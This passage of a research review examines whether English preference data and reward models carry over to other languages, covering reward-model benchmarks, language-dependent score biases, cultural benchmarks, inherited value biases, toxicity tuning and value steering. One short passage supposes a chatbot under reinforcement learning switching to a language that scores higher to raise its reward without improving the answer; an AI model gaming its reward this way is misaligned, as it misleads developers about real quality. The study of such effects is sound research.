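Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, once starting from Llama 3.2 3B and once from Qwen2.5 3B. They then tested the models on a translation of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses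 the higher score.

The table shows the English reward model's lead over the one trained in the test language, in percentage points. The "without reasoning" columns average the other three categories (chat, hard chat and safety).

| Test language | Llama: all categories | Llama: without reasoning | Qwen: all categories | Qwen: without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
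| Italian | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 4.6 | −2.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 |

The English reward models came out ahead in all eight overall comparisons. But in Korean and Chinese, most or all of their lead came from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. Without that category, the Chinese-trained models did better in Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat, where guessing gives 50%, the English-trained Llama scored 54.7% and the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7%. The English-trained Qwen scored 11 points lower than the Chinese-trained Qwen.

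Chat is a weak point for other reward models too. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested existing reward models on a version of RewardBench translated into 23 languages. On average, models that output a score directly lost more than 8% of their English accuracy, while language models that judge by writing out a verdict lost 3%. Among the ten best models, two that output scores directly lost 21 and 10 points on chat.

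#### Why English might transfer best

Hong and colleagues think English training does the least damage to what the model learned in pretraining. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and recorded its final internal state for each version as a long list of numbers. They combined the five lists into a matrix and divided its largest singular value by the sum of all five singular values. The result is 1 if the lists all point in the same direction and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another, so a rise towards 1 means the internal states for different languages have become more alike. English training changed this measure least and Korean training changed it most.

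This explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the English reward models learned from original text while the others learned from machine translations. Translation software can garble code and mathematical notation, and the Korean and Chinese reward models fell furthest behind on reasoning. Wu's team isolated this kind of damage in their fine-tuning data by translating text into another language and back. Training an English reward model on text translated into Korean and back would show how much of the English lead comes from clean data.

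Evidence from finished reward models is less favorable to English. Anugraha and colleagues report that R3, a family of reward models trained only on English data, got the best results on the English RewardBench but did worse than the team's multilingual models on three multilingual benchmarks, including the Indonesian set with native speakers' choices. This is a reason not to treat English data as sufficient, but it doesn't overturn the controlled result, because R3 and the multilingual models may differ in more than the language of their data.

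### The same judgements in every language

The larger problem with the controlled comparison is that all five reward models learned from the same judgements, because translating a pair doesn't change its label. The test is also translated, so its correct answers are English-language judgements too. A reward model that had learned what Korean speakers prefer would lose points wherever those speakers disagree with the original annotators.

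The experiment therefore holds values fixed and varies only the language of the text. It shows that a reward model's skill at scoring responses carries over from English to other languages, at least on average. Neither the training nor the test used local judgements, so the experiment can't show whether the English-trained model's scores match local values.

Benchmark makers may also remove the items on which societies are most likely to differ. When Gureja and colleagues checked their translations, they dropped prompts with English-specific concepts that might not exist in other languages. Dropping these prompts makes accuracy easier to compare across 23 languages but the benchmark less informative about culture.

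Hong and colleagues also tuned a chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B. It wrote four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those pairs with DPO. Training with the English reward model's labels raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, and worked at least as well as training with same-language labels in all four languages. But another language model judged the answers, so this experiment has no local judgements either. In the Japanese experiment, where the judges did vary, the choice of judges mattered about as much as the language of the text, or more.

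#### A test written in Korean

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, ran a more local test, using 90 prompts they wrote in Korean, mostly about Korean culture. They collected answers from 31 models, and fifteen annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired answers rated above 3 with answers rated 2 or below. Four reward models trained only on English preferences picked the higher-rated answer in 81% to 90% of the 818 pairs. The best of them did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

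An English-trained reward model can therefore agree with people who judge Korean answers, at least when one answer is much better than the other. But two of the reward models did badly when the difference was factual. An annotator inserted false information into good answers, and the two models scored the original above the altered version in only 39% and 43% of 54 pairs, which is no better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o picked the original in about two thirds of the pairs. Son and colleagues didn't train a Korean reward model for comparison, so it's unclear whether Korean preference data would have helped.

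### Which score differences cancel

Some differences between languages in a reward model's scores have no effect on tuning, while others can reverse the result. A little algebra separates them. Write the score of response y to prompt x in language L as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(L) + c(L, y)

Here q is the score that the same content would get in English, b is a bonus that every response in L receives, and c is a bonus that depends on both the language and the content. In English, b and c are zero. For two responses A and B in the same language, the difference is

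r(x, A) − r(x, B) = q(x, A) − q(x, B) + c(L, A) − c(L, B)

The constant bonus b cancels out, but the content bonus c remains. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both cannot change which response wins or by how much.

For example, a user asks whether an ageing parent should move into a care home. Response A gives priority to the parent's own wishes, and response B to the family's duty to provide care. The invented scores are:

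| Scores | A | B | A − B | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Hindi, with a constant bonus of 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Hindi, with a further bonus of 1 for B's content | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The constant bonus more than doubles both Hindi scores but doesn't change the preference. The content bonus reverses the preference, although it is only a third as large.

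Reinforcement learning works the same way. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes b. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would remove a difference in scale, such as Hindi scores that are all twice as far apart. RLHF without this division would not remove a difference in scale, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the best possible model as halving the drift penalty β.

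This all assumes that the compared responses are in the same language. If the chatbot can answer a Hindi question in English, the Hindi version of B (4.5) scores higher than the English version of A (2.0), although A has the better content score. In the model that maximises the RLHF objective with β = 0.5, a constant bonus of 3 would multiply the odds of answering in Hindi instead of English by exp(3 / 0.5), or about 400. The bonus would also affect a filter with a fixed cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 3 would accept both Hindi answers and reject both English ones.

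A reward model needs the content bonus c if people's values differ between languages, so c is not always an error. If Hindi speakers on average put B ahead of A by 0.5, the scores in the last row are right and those in the second row are wrong. An English reward model that ranks the Hindi responses exactly as it ranks the English ones is consistent across languages, but it trains the chatbot to give the answer that Hindi speakers like less. A translated benchmark would count the last row as a mistake.

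### Tuning on rankings within a language

In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott built a tuning method on this cancellation. They argued that DPO needs only a consistent ranking within each language, so a reward model trained on English preferences should be enough even if its scores aren't comparable between languages.

Their chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in English and six other European languages, and the reward model scored them all. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. They rejected the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found this better than rejecting the worst response. They then ran DPO on these pairs, either one language at a time or all together.

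On a set of tests covering reading, knowledge and common sense, the method improved EuroLLM 9B in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training setup, by up to 3.6 points. SFT on translated example answers mostly made the model worse. For a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, the paper reports 11 gains out of 14 in its text, but its table shows seven. No score for that model changed by more than 0.6 points.

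The results on open-ended prompts were clearer. According to one judge model, both tuned chatbots beat their originals in all seven languages, with win rates from 54% to 66%. A second judge model gave EuroLLM smaller wins in every language except English, and gave Aya win rates slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The method also helped EuroLLM in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, so English-derived rankings can be useful in languages with little training data.

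A constant bonus may not cancel throughout the experiment, because some pairs in the joint training apparently compared responses in different languages. The researchers checked that these pairs did not simply favor English, which rules out the simplest version of the problem. They didn't measure the reward model's ranking accuracy separately in each language, and none of their tests concerned values.

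#### Scoring foreign answers to an English prompt

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding*, Yang and colleagues did without a separate reward model. The DPO formula contains a score for each response, so any model that has been through English DPO can also act as a reward model, provided that the researchers still have its starting model π₀. The new step was to score each foreign-language response as an answer to the English version of its prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the foreign language:

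score = β log( π(y | English prompt) / π₀(y | English prompt) ) − α · (length of y)

The last term penalizes long answers, with strength α. For Spanish, Russian, German and French responses, this score agreed with GPT-4o's choice 61% to 69% of the time. The same model's scores agreed only 54% to 57% of the time when the prompt was in the language of the response, and 46% to 48% when the responses were translated into English before scoring.

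A constant bonus can't explain these differences, because all the responses to a prompt were in the same language. Changing the language of the prompt must have changed how the model scored the content of the responses. With only 100 pairs per language, each figure could be off by nearly 10 points, but the order was the same in all four languages.

Yang and colleagues then used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. After two rounds, Llama 3 8B's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across English and the four other languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Correcting for answer length removed slightly more than half of the gain. In a separate run, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

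This may be the most literal way to apply English preferences to other languages, since the method scores a Bengali answer as a reply to an English question. The method improves how well models follow instructions, but Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

### Higher scores for languages with less data

Real reward models have bonuses of both kinds. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages with four reward models and four language models acting as judges. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian and French versions the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of web pages (rank correlation −0.81). The judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point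 scale.

A test that only compares pairs would almost completely miss this difference in scores between languages. One Skywork reward model ranked safety pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one pair, a user asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse response accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it, even though the model ranked the better response first in both languages.

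Zhou and colleagues found that giving each language its own constant correction closed an average of 61% of the gap in acceptance rates. Most of the gap therefore behaves like b. The rest has other causes. Scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and some items scored unusually high or low in particular languages. These item-specific differences are the c term. They accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores and can change rankings.

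Nobody knows how much of that 18.8% reflects values, because translation errors would produce the same pattern. The items come from M-RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues describe them as professionally translated by people, but Gureja's team reports translating them with Google Translate and then having people filter the results.

The reason for the higher scores is also unsettled. Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages whose text was less predictable to the underlying model did get higher average scores. But language still helped predict the scores after they controlled for predictability, and within a single language, the less predictable chat responses mostly scored lower.

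The constant part is harmless to CroCo's single-language pairs and to implicit cross-lingual rewarding. It could cause harm in reinforcement learning if the chatbot can switch languages, since switching to a language that gets higher scores would raise its reward without improving the answer. Zhou and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

### Rewarding the culturally fitting answer

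*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark in which the right answer depends on the culture. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. A reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

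Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge, had the highest overall score at 76.5%. The best model that outputs a score directly reached 73.0%. Reward models did well on safety in every culture. Values were the hardest domain, and results varied most between cultures in that domain.

INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose preference data is entirely in English, had the highest English score of the top ten (77.5%) and the lowest Vietnamese score (64.3%). This is consistent with English preferences fitting English-speaking cultures best. Skywork's best reward model fits this pattern less well, because it scored higher in German and Japanese than in English.

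#### How the "correct" answers were made

CARB's questions about values come from the World Values Survey, and GPT-4o translated them. Strong language models then wrote the correct responses using a reference text about the right culture, while language models given texts about other cultures wrote the wrong ones. A program checked that the correct responses stayed close to their references. Three annotators examined 200 sets of responses for each culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

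A correct response is therefore one that matches a reference text, whether or not people in that culture would prefer it. To choose it, a reward model has to recognize which description fits a country such as Korea. It needs this knowledge to apply Korean values, but, as with the CARE scores, describing a norm accurately is not the same as favoring it. Like majority labels, reference texts can hide disagreement within a country.

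Some reward models didn't seem to use the relevant knowledge. The researchers edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture in several ways. The strongest reward models changed their scores most when the edit altered the central cultural fact. The weaker ones reacted more to edits that removed a country label, changed the language or rephrased the response.

The team also translated responses into ten languages, kept the original prompt, and checked how much the scores changed. Consistency varied with the underlying model and the language of the prompt. One reward model gave fairly consistent scores when the prompt was in Chinese, while two others favored English responses. Better reward models were generally more consistent, but none was completely consistent.

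#### What a translated benchmark failed to predict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict the results of tuning. They used 17 reward models to tune copies of the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO and tested the copies on three sets of questions about culture and regional knowledge. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark, explained less than 10%.

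CARB had an advantage because the later tests also concern cultural knowledge. GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and also graded two of the three tests. The translated benchmark's failure is more informative. A developer who compared reward models by their accuracy on translated English judgements would have learned very little about which one would produce the most culturally appropriate chatbot.

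The two kinds of skill can also change separately. The researchers retrained RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on preference data that included native speakers' ratings from CARE and their own cultural examples. Its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, but on the same parts of M-RewardBench it rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. Some of the rise on CARB may come from learning how its correct answers are built, if the team made its own training examples in a similar way. Still, a single reward model can learn from judgements made in several cultures, as long as the prompt shows which culture's standards apply, so a developer doesn't have to choose between an English reward model and a separate one for every language.

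### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a reward model gets some of its values from the language model it was built on, not just from preference data.

The researchers used a method called exhaustive token search, which works because a reward model can score any response, however short. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. They did this for 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, with ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. To measure values from the rankings, they used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skill, freedom) or communion (love, friendship, family).

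Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values. The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

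The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave these words, before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues compared each Llama 3 chat model with each Gemma 2 chat model, across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Relative to Gemma, Llama favored "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

#### How much preference data it takes

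To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two shrank early in training, then levelled off without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank more with more data, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to remove most of it.

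Reward models built on Qwen favored communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after training on 100,000 preference pairs. Another team's two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

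This last result complicates the explanation for why English reward models transfer so well. Hong and colleagues think they transfer because English training leaves the base model's representations largely intact. If they are right, the property that lets an English reward model score Korean answers could also keep more of the base model's values in its scores. No experiment has tested this connection, but Hong and colleagues used 86,000 pairs, fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to remove most of the Llama–Gemma gap.

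A separate Korean reward model could still favour the same values as the English one. If a developer builds the two from the same copy of Llama, both start with Llama's values, and a few thousand Korean judgements are unlikely to displace them.

Christian and colleagues asked all their questions in English and used English word lists. The Chinese character for love still turned up among the tokens that Gemma favored over Llama, because their search covered the whole vocabulary. It is therefore unknown whether a Llama reward model also favors agency when the question is in Hindi. Testing this would require some changes to the method, because tokenizers often split Hindi words into several tokens, and a search over single tokens would miss most of the relevant words.

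## Why transfer is weaker in some languages

The best-measured effect of English tuning on other languages is a change in toxicity (insults, threats, obscenities and similar text), not in moral or political stance. The experiments work like the one on left- and right-wing opinions, but they cover up to 20 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so researchers can look for what the languages with weak transfer have in common.

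Toxicity is only a partial proxy for values, because nearly everyone wants fewer threats and slurs, while people who share a language disagree about welfare or abortion. Most languages probably separate abuse from ordinary speech in roughly the same way, so a multilingual model has a good chance of learning one concept of abuse that covers them all. A toxicity test also has only one desirable direction, and bland or incoherent text scores very well on it. The political experiment compared models tuned towards opposite sides, and merely becoming bland or incoherent couldn't have moved them in both directions.

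### English pairs and 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They prompted the models in 17 languages with text designed to provoke toxic continuations, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages. It also gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict.

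| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 26% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 37% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 22% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 16% |

The effect is large in every model, including the two Llamas, which were trained on little text in other languages. It is smaller in the bigger models, but this may be due to the tuning method rather than size. The researchers retrained all the parameters of the two smallest models, but for the others they used a form of LoRA that changed less than 2% of the parameters. When they used LoRA on BLOOM 1.7B as well, it stayed more toxic than the fully retrained version.

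Transfer was uneven. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

### The same units in many languages

Li and colleagues also looked inside mGPT for the cause. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of small units, or neurons. A unit compares the layer's current internal state x with a stored pattern k, and adds a list of numbers w to the state in proportion to the match:

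layer output = sum over all units j of a(j) · w(j), where a(j) = f(k(j) · x)

The dot product k(j) · x is large when the two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The function f passes on large positive values almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to about zero. Adding w(j) to the state makes certain words more likely to come next.

To find the units that contribute to toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones using mGPT's internal states. Of the model's 196,608 units, they picked the 100 whose output vectors, w, pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction. Thirty-six of these were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Turning down those 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without further training. English DPO also made the same units less active in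 all 17 languages.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because toxicity fell when the researchers changed the units. It is less clear what the units do. Some promote words about sex in several languages at once, but the researchers couldn't name a toxic theme for 16 of the 36, which promote things like word endings and capital letters. Another unit promotes "criticism", "politician" and "gender" along with "insult". Suppressing it might make a model less likely to write about politics in any language, and a toxicity score can't detect that side effect on value questions.

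The formula also gives a possible reason why some languages benefit less. If a Hindi insult produces an internal state that matches k poorly, the unit contributes little to toxic Hindi, so suppressing it removes little of the toxicity. The rest comes from other units, which the English pairs may never have activated.

Li and colleagues tested this idea with sentence retrieval. For 200 toxic prompts, they checked how often the model's internal state for a translated prompt was closest to its state for the English counterpart. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy tended to have larger percentage falls in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

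Languages that mGPT represents similarly to English gained more from English tuning. Their representations may be closer to English because they had more pretraining text or because they use the same script. The four languages with the weakest transfer had the least pretraining text of the 17, and three of them use a different script from English.

### Supervised tuning against DPO

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) repeated the toxicity experiment on newer models, extended it to stereotypes, and paid more attention to what the tuning damaged. They screened seven chat models in 20 languages and dropped three that too often replied in the wrong language. Llama 3 8B replied in the prompt's language 15% of the time, Mistral 7B 31% and Gemma 2 2B 54%. The four remaining models, Aya 23 8B, Aya Expanse 8B,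 Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, did so 72% to 83% of the time.

For toxicity, the researchers used the same English pairs as Li and colleagues. They ran DPO on the pairs and, separately, SFT on only the preferred text from each pair. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and give the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over the other languages.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
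|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.481 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

SFT made every model more toxic, and so did SFT on a larger set of 95,000 inoffensive news comments. SFT and DPO presumably had different effects because only DPO uses the rejected half of each pair. SFT on ordinary text may also have undone some of these chat models' earlier safety training. Either way, a finding about English SFT doesn't necessarily apply to preference tuning.

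Two annotators read the DPO models' continuations and found that the models often treated a hateful prompt as a quotation and continued with a news report about it. This lowers toxicity, and readers may prefer it, but it changes the genre of the text and does not make the models kinder in any obvious sense. A similar change in answers to political questions, such as reporting what each side says, would look like movement towards neutrality.

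#### Stereotypes

SFT reduced stereotyping better than DPO did. Training on 95,000 English sentences with the demographic details changed, so that "women like shopping" might become "men like shopping", lowered bias scores on nearly all models and tests. DPO worked well only for the Aya models, but it used only 1,100 pairs, and the learning curves suggest that a larger set might have done more.

SFT may have been less successful than it appears. Two of the three tests measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. The ideal score is 50%, but a model that can't distinguish the sentences would also score 50%. The SFT models lost much of their ability to answer factual questions, so some of their movement towards 50% may be due to damage. In English, Llama 3.1's improvement on a question-answering test was largely confined to age and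 gender, two of the three traits varied in the training sentences. In the other languages, most other kinds of bias fell too, which a general disruption to the model could explain. If the improvement came from learning about age and gender, it should not have been broader in those languages than in English.

### Losses of fluency and language consistency

Detoxification makes models less fluent, but perplexity alone exaggerates the loss. More hate is the predictable continuation of a hateful prompt, so a model that changes the subject has higher perplexity even if its new sentence is well written. Li and colleagues make this point about their own figures. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided the problem by using neutral prompts, such as "The door was already open". They still found that DPO made both Aya models less fluent, so at least part of the loss is real.

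The evidence on other abilities is mixed. Li and colleagues tested BLOOM 7.1B on three sets of multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and no score changed by more than 0.7 points. But many of the scores were between 27% and 34%, not far above guessing, so the model had little ability to lose. They also found that wording became less varied after DPO in most of their models, but Neplenbroek and colleagues, using a different measure, found that it became more varied.

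A more serious problem is that a tuned model may stop responding in the language of the prompt. DPO on the toxicity pairs lowered Llama 3.1's language consistency, but not that of the Aya models. In the paper's opening example, Llama 3.1 continues a German prompt with abuse before tuning, and with harmless text that is not in German afterwards. A test that scores only toxicity would count this as successful transfer.

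The researchers therefore compared the scores with and without the switched answers. The result hardly changed for Llama 3.1, whose toxicity fell from 0.551 to 0.367 with all answers included and from 0.539 to 0.341 without the switched ones.

This check is also flawed, because the score comes from the worst of up to 25 answers. Suppose each German answer has a 4% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic answer is 64% with 25 answers but only 46% with 15. If tuning makes ten of the 25 answers switch to English, leaving 15 in German, the German score improves even though German answers are just as likely to be toxic as before. Averaging over the remaining answers would avoid this. The Aya results are safer evidence, since those models became much less toxic while keeping to the right language about as often as before.

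Tuning can make a model either less or more likely to answer in the prompt's language. The base version of Llama 3 8B did so 59% of the time, compared with 15% for the chat version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 40% in the base version to 81% in the chat version, probably because Meta trained the later chat model on instructions in eight languages.

### Values as directions inside a model

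The toxicity experiments show that tuning can act on units that many languages share. For moral concepts, researchers have mostly looked for shared directions instead. The idea is that a concept such as fairness corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and that moving the state in that direction strengthens the concept's influence.

The usual method is a difference of means. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, used pairs of texts with opposite positions on a concept. They fed both texts to the model, recorded its internal state at the last token of each, and averaged the differences over N pairs:

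v = (1/N) · sum over all pairs of (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the state for the text that fits the concept and r⁻ the state for the text that violates it.

Suppose a model represented each text with two numbers, rather than the thousands real models use. Two fair English texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two unfair ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, v, is (2, 0). The second number varies, perhaps with the topic, but it cancels because it varies in the same way in both groups. To classify a new pair, the researchers take the dot product of v with each text's state and check whether the fair text scores higher. If fair and unfair Hindi texts differed only in the second number, the English direction would be useless for classifying them.

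#### Mostly one-way transfer

Xu and colleagues did this for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and duty-based ethics, in English and in machine translations into 15 other languages. They tested chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOM with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To measure transfer, they classified pairs in one language using a direction from another, then compared the accuracy with that of the first language's own direction.

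In Llama 2 and Qwen, directions from the dominant languages often worked better in other languages than those languages' own directions did. The reverse was much less common. In BLOOM, where English was only 30% of the pretraining text, transfer was more balanced, except in languages with extremely little data.

Some of this one-way pattern could be an artefact. The English pairs were originals and the rest were translations, so the English directions may have been less noisy. A language with high accuracy also has less room to gain from a direction taken from another language. But all the models were given the same translations, so translation can't explain why BLOOM differed from Llama 2. The mix of languages in pretraining is a more plausible explanation.

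#### Chinese values in six languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* uses dilemmas first written in Chinese instead of English. A language model wrote them based on news reports from the *People's Daily*, covering 12 official social values such as harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. People then filtered the dilemmas and checked their translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it.

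The researchers calculated a difference of means for each value, scaled it to length 1, and added it to the state h while the model was running:

new h = h + α · v

α sets the strength of the push. The push was applied only in the layers where the two kinds of action were furthest apart, and only when the state already pointed somewhat towards v, so that unrelated questions were not affected.

The researchers take the gains in the five other languages as a sign of partial sharing. In the main comparison of steering methods, gains depended heavily on the starting score. Mistral 7B gained 20 points in Chinese, where it started at 64, and 2 in Russian, where it started at 91. Llama 3.1 8B gained 18 points in Russian, its weakest of the four languages compared, and 4 to 5 in the rest. Much of this variation probably reflects how far each score could rise more than differences in transfer. The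 results also warrant some caution because one rival method's result adds up to 106 on what looks like a 100-point scale.

The values in this test may not be distinctively Chinese. The rejected actions put short-term or personal gain first, so the direction may mainly separate duty from selfishness. People in most countries would choose duty in a made-up dilemma, just as they would choose less abuse. A dilemma between patriotism and personal freedom, with respectable arguments on both sides, would be a better test of contested values.

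#### What steering can show about tuning

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, extracted directions for ten basic values, such as tradition and security, from English conversations. Adding these directions also changed the models' answers to values questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. This partly answers whether a direction from English text works in another language, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still calls an open question.

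Models therefore have value directions that work in several languages, but preference tuning may not use them. Steering experiments don't show that it does, because the researcher chooses the direction v in advance and can raise its strength α until the model's output changes.

How researchers extract a value's direction also matters. Han and colleagues extracted each direction twice, once from answers models gave without any instruction about values and once from answers they gave when told to prioritise the value. The two directions overlapped only partly. The part found only in the instructed direction made the models more compliant even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A direction extracted from instructed answers is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned in training.

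A better test would record the internal states for the same Hindi questions before and after English tuning, and check whether the change points along v. The measurements of the 36 units in mGPT come close to this, since they cover the same prompts in 17 languages before and after DPO. Nobody seems to have made similar measurements for a political or moral stance.

### Testing the explanations

#### Amount of data

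Neplenbroek and colleagues tested six possible predictors of transfer. One was each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The other five measured similarity to English in language family, geography, syntax, shared tokens and the model's internal states for translated sentences. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the fall in toxicity after DPO. A positive correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages that scored higher on the predictor.

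| Model | Web data | Family | Geography | Syntax | Shared tokens | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.04 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
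| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

The researchers conclude that the amount of web data predicts transfer best, with moderate correlations in every model except the two Aya models, and that language family, geography and syntax don't predict it significantly. Web data does have the highest average correlation in the table, at 0.30 over the six models, but language family is only slightly lower at 0.25 and correlates positively with transfer in every model.

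The paper reports that the link with web data is significant for all four Gemma and Llama models. But with 16 languages, a rank correlation normally has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, and only base Gemma's correlation with web data does. The direction of the link is also inconsistent on stereotypes, where both Gemma models improved less in languages with more web data.

The Aya exception fits the data explanation in one way. Cohere deliberately trained those models on 23 languages, including all but one of the languages in the toxicity test, and once a model has been trained on enough of a language, more data may make little difference. Czech also supports the data explanation. It uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad family as English, yet it was among the weakest languages in mGPT, which was trained on little Czech. Dutch is hard to fit to any explanation.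 It was among the strongest languages in mGPT but among the weak ones for Neplenbroek and colleagues, who group it with languages that have less training data, although the web has far more Dutch than Hindi.

#### Similarity to English

Language similarity may matter more than the table suggests, because differences in the amount of data can hide its effect. Xu and colleagues compared the value directions of every pair of languages and found that the similarity between directions barely correlated with how related the languages were. Within groups of languages with similar amounts of data, the correlation rose to between 0.36 and 0.78 for family similarity and between 0.32 and 0.67 for syntactic similarity.

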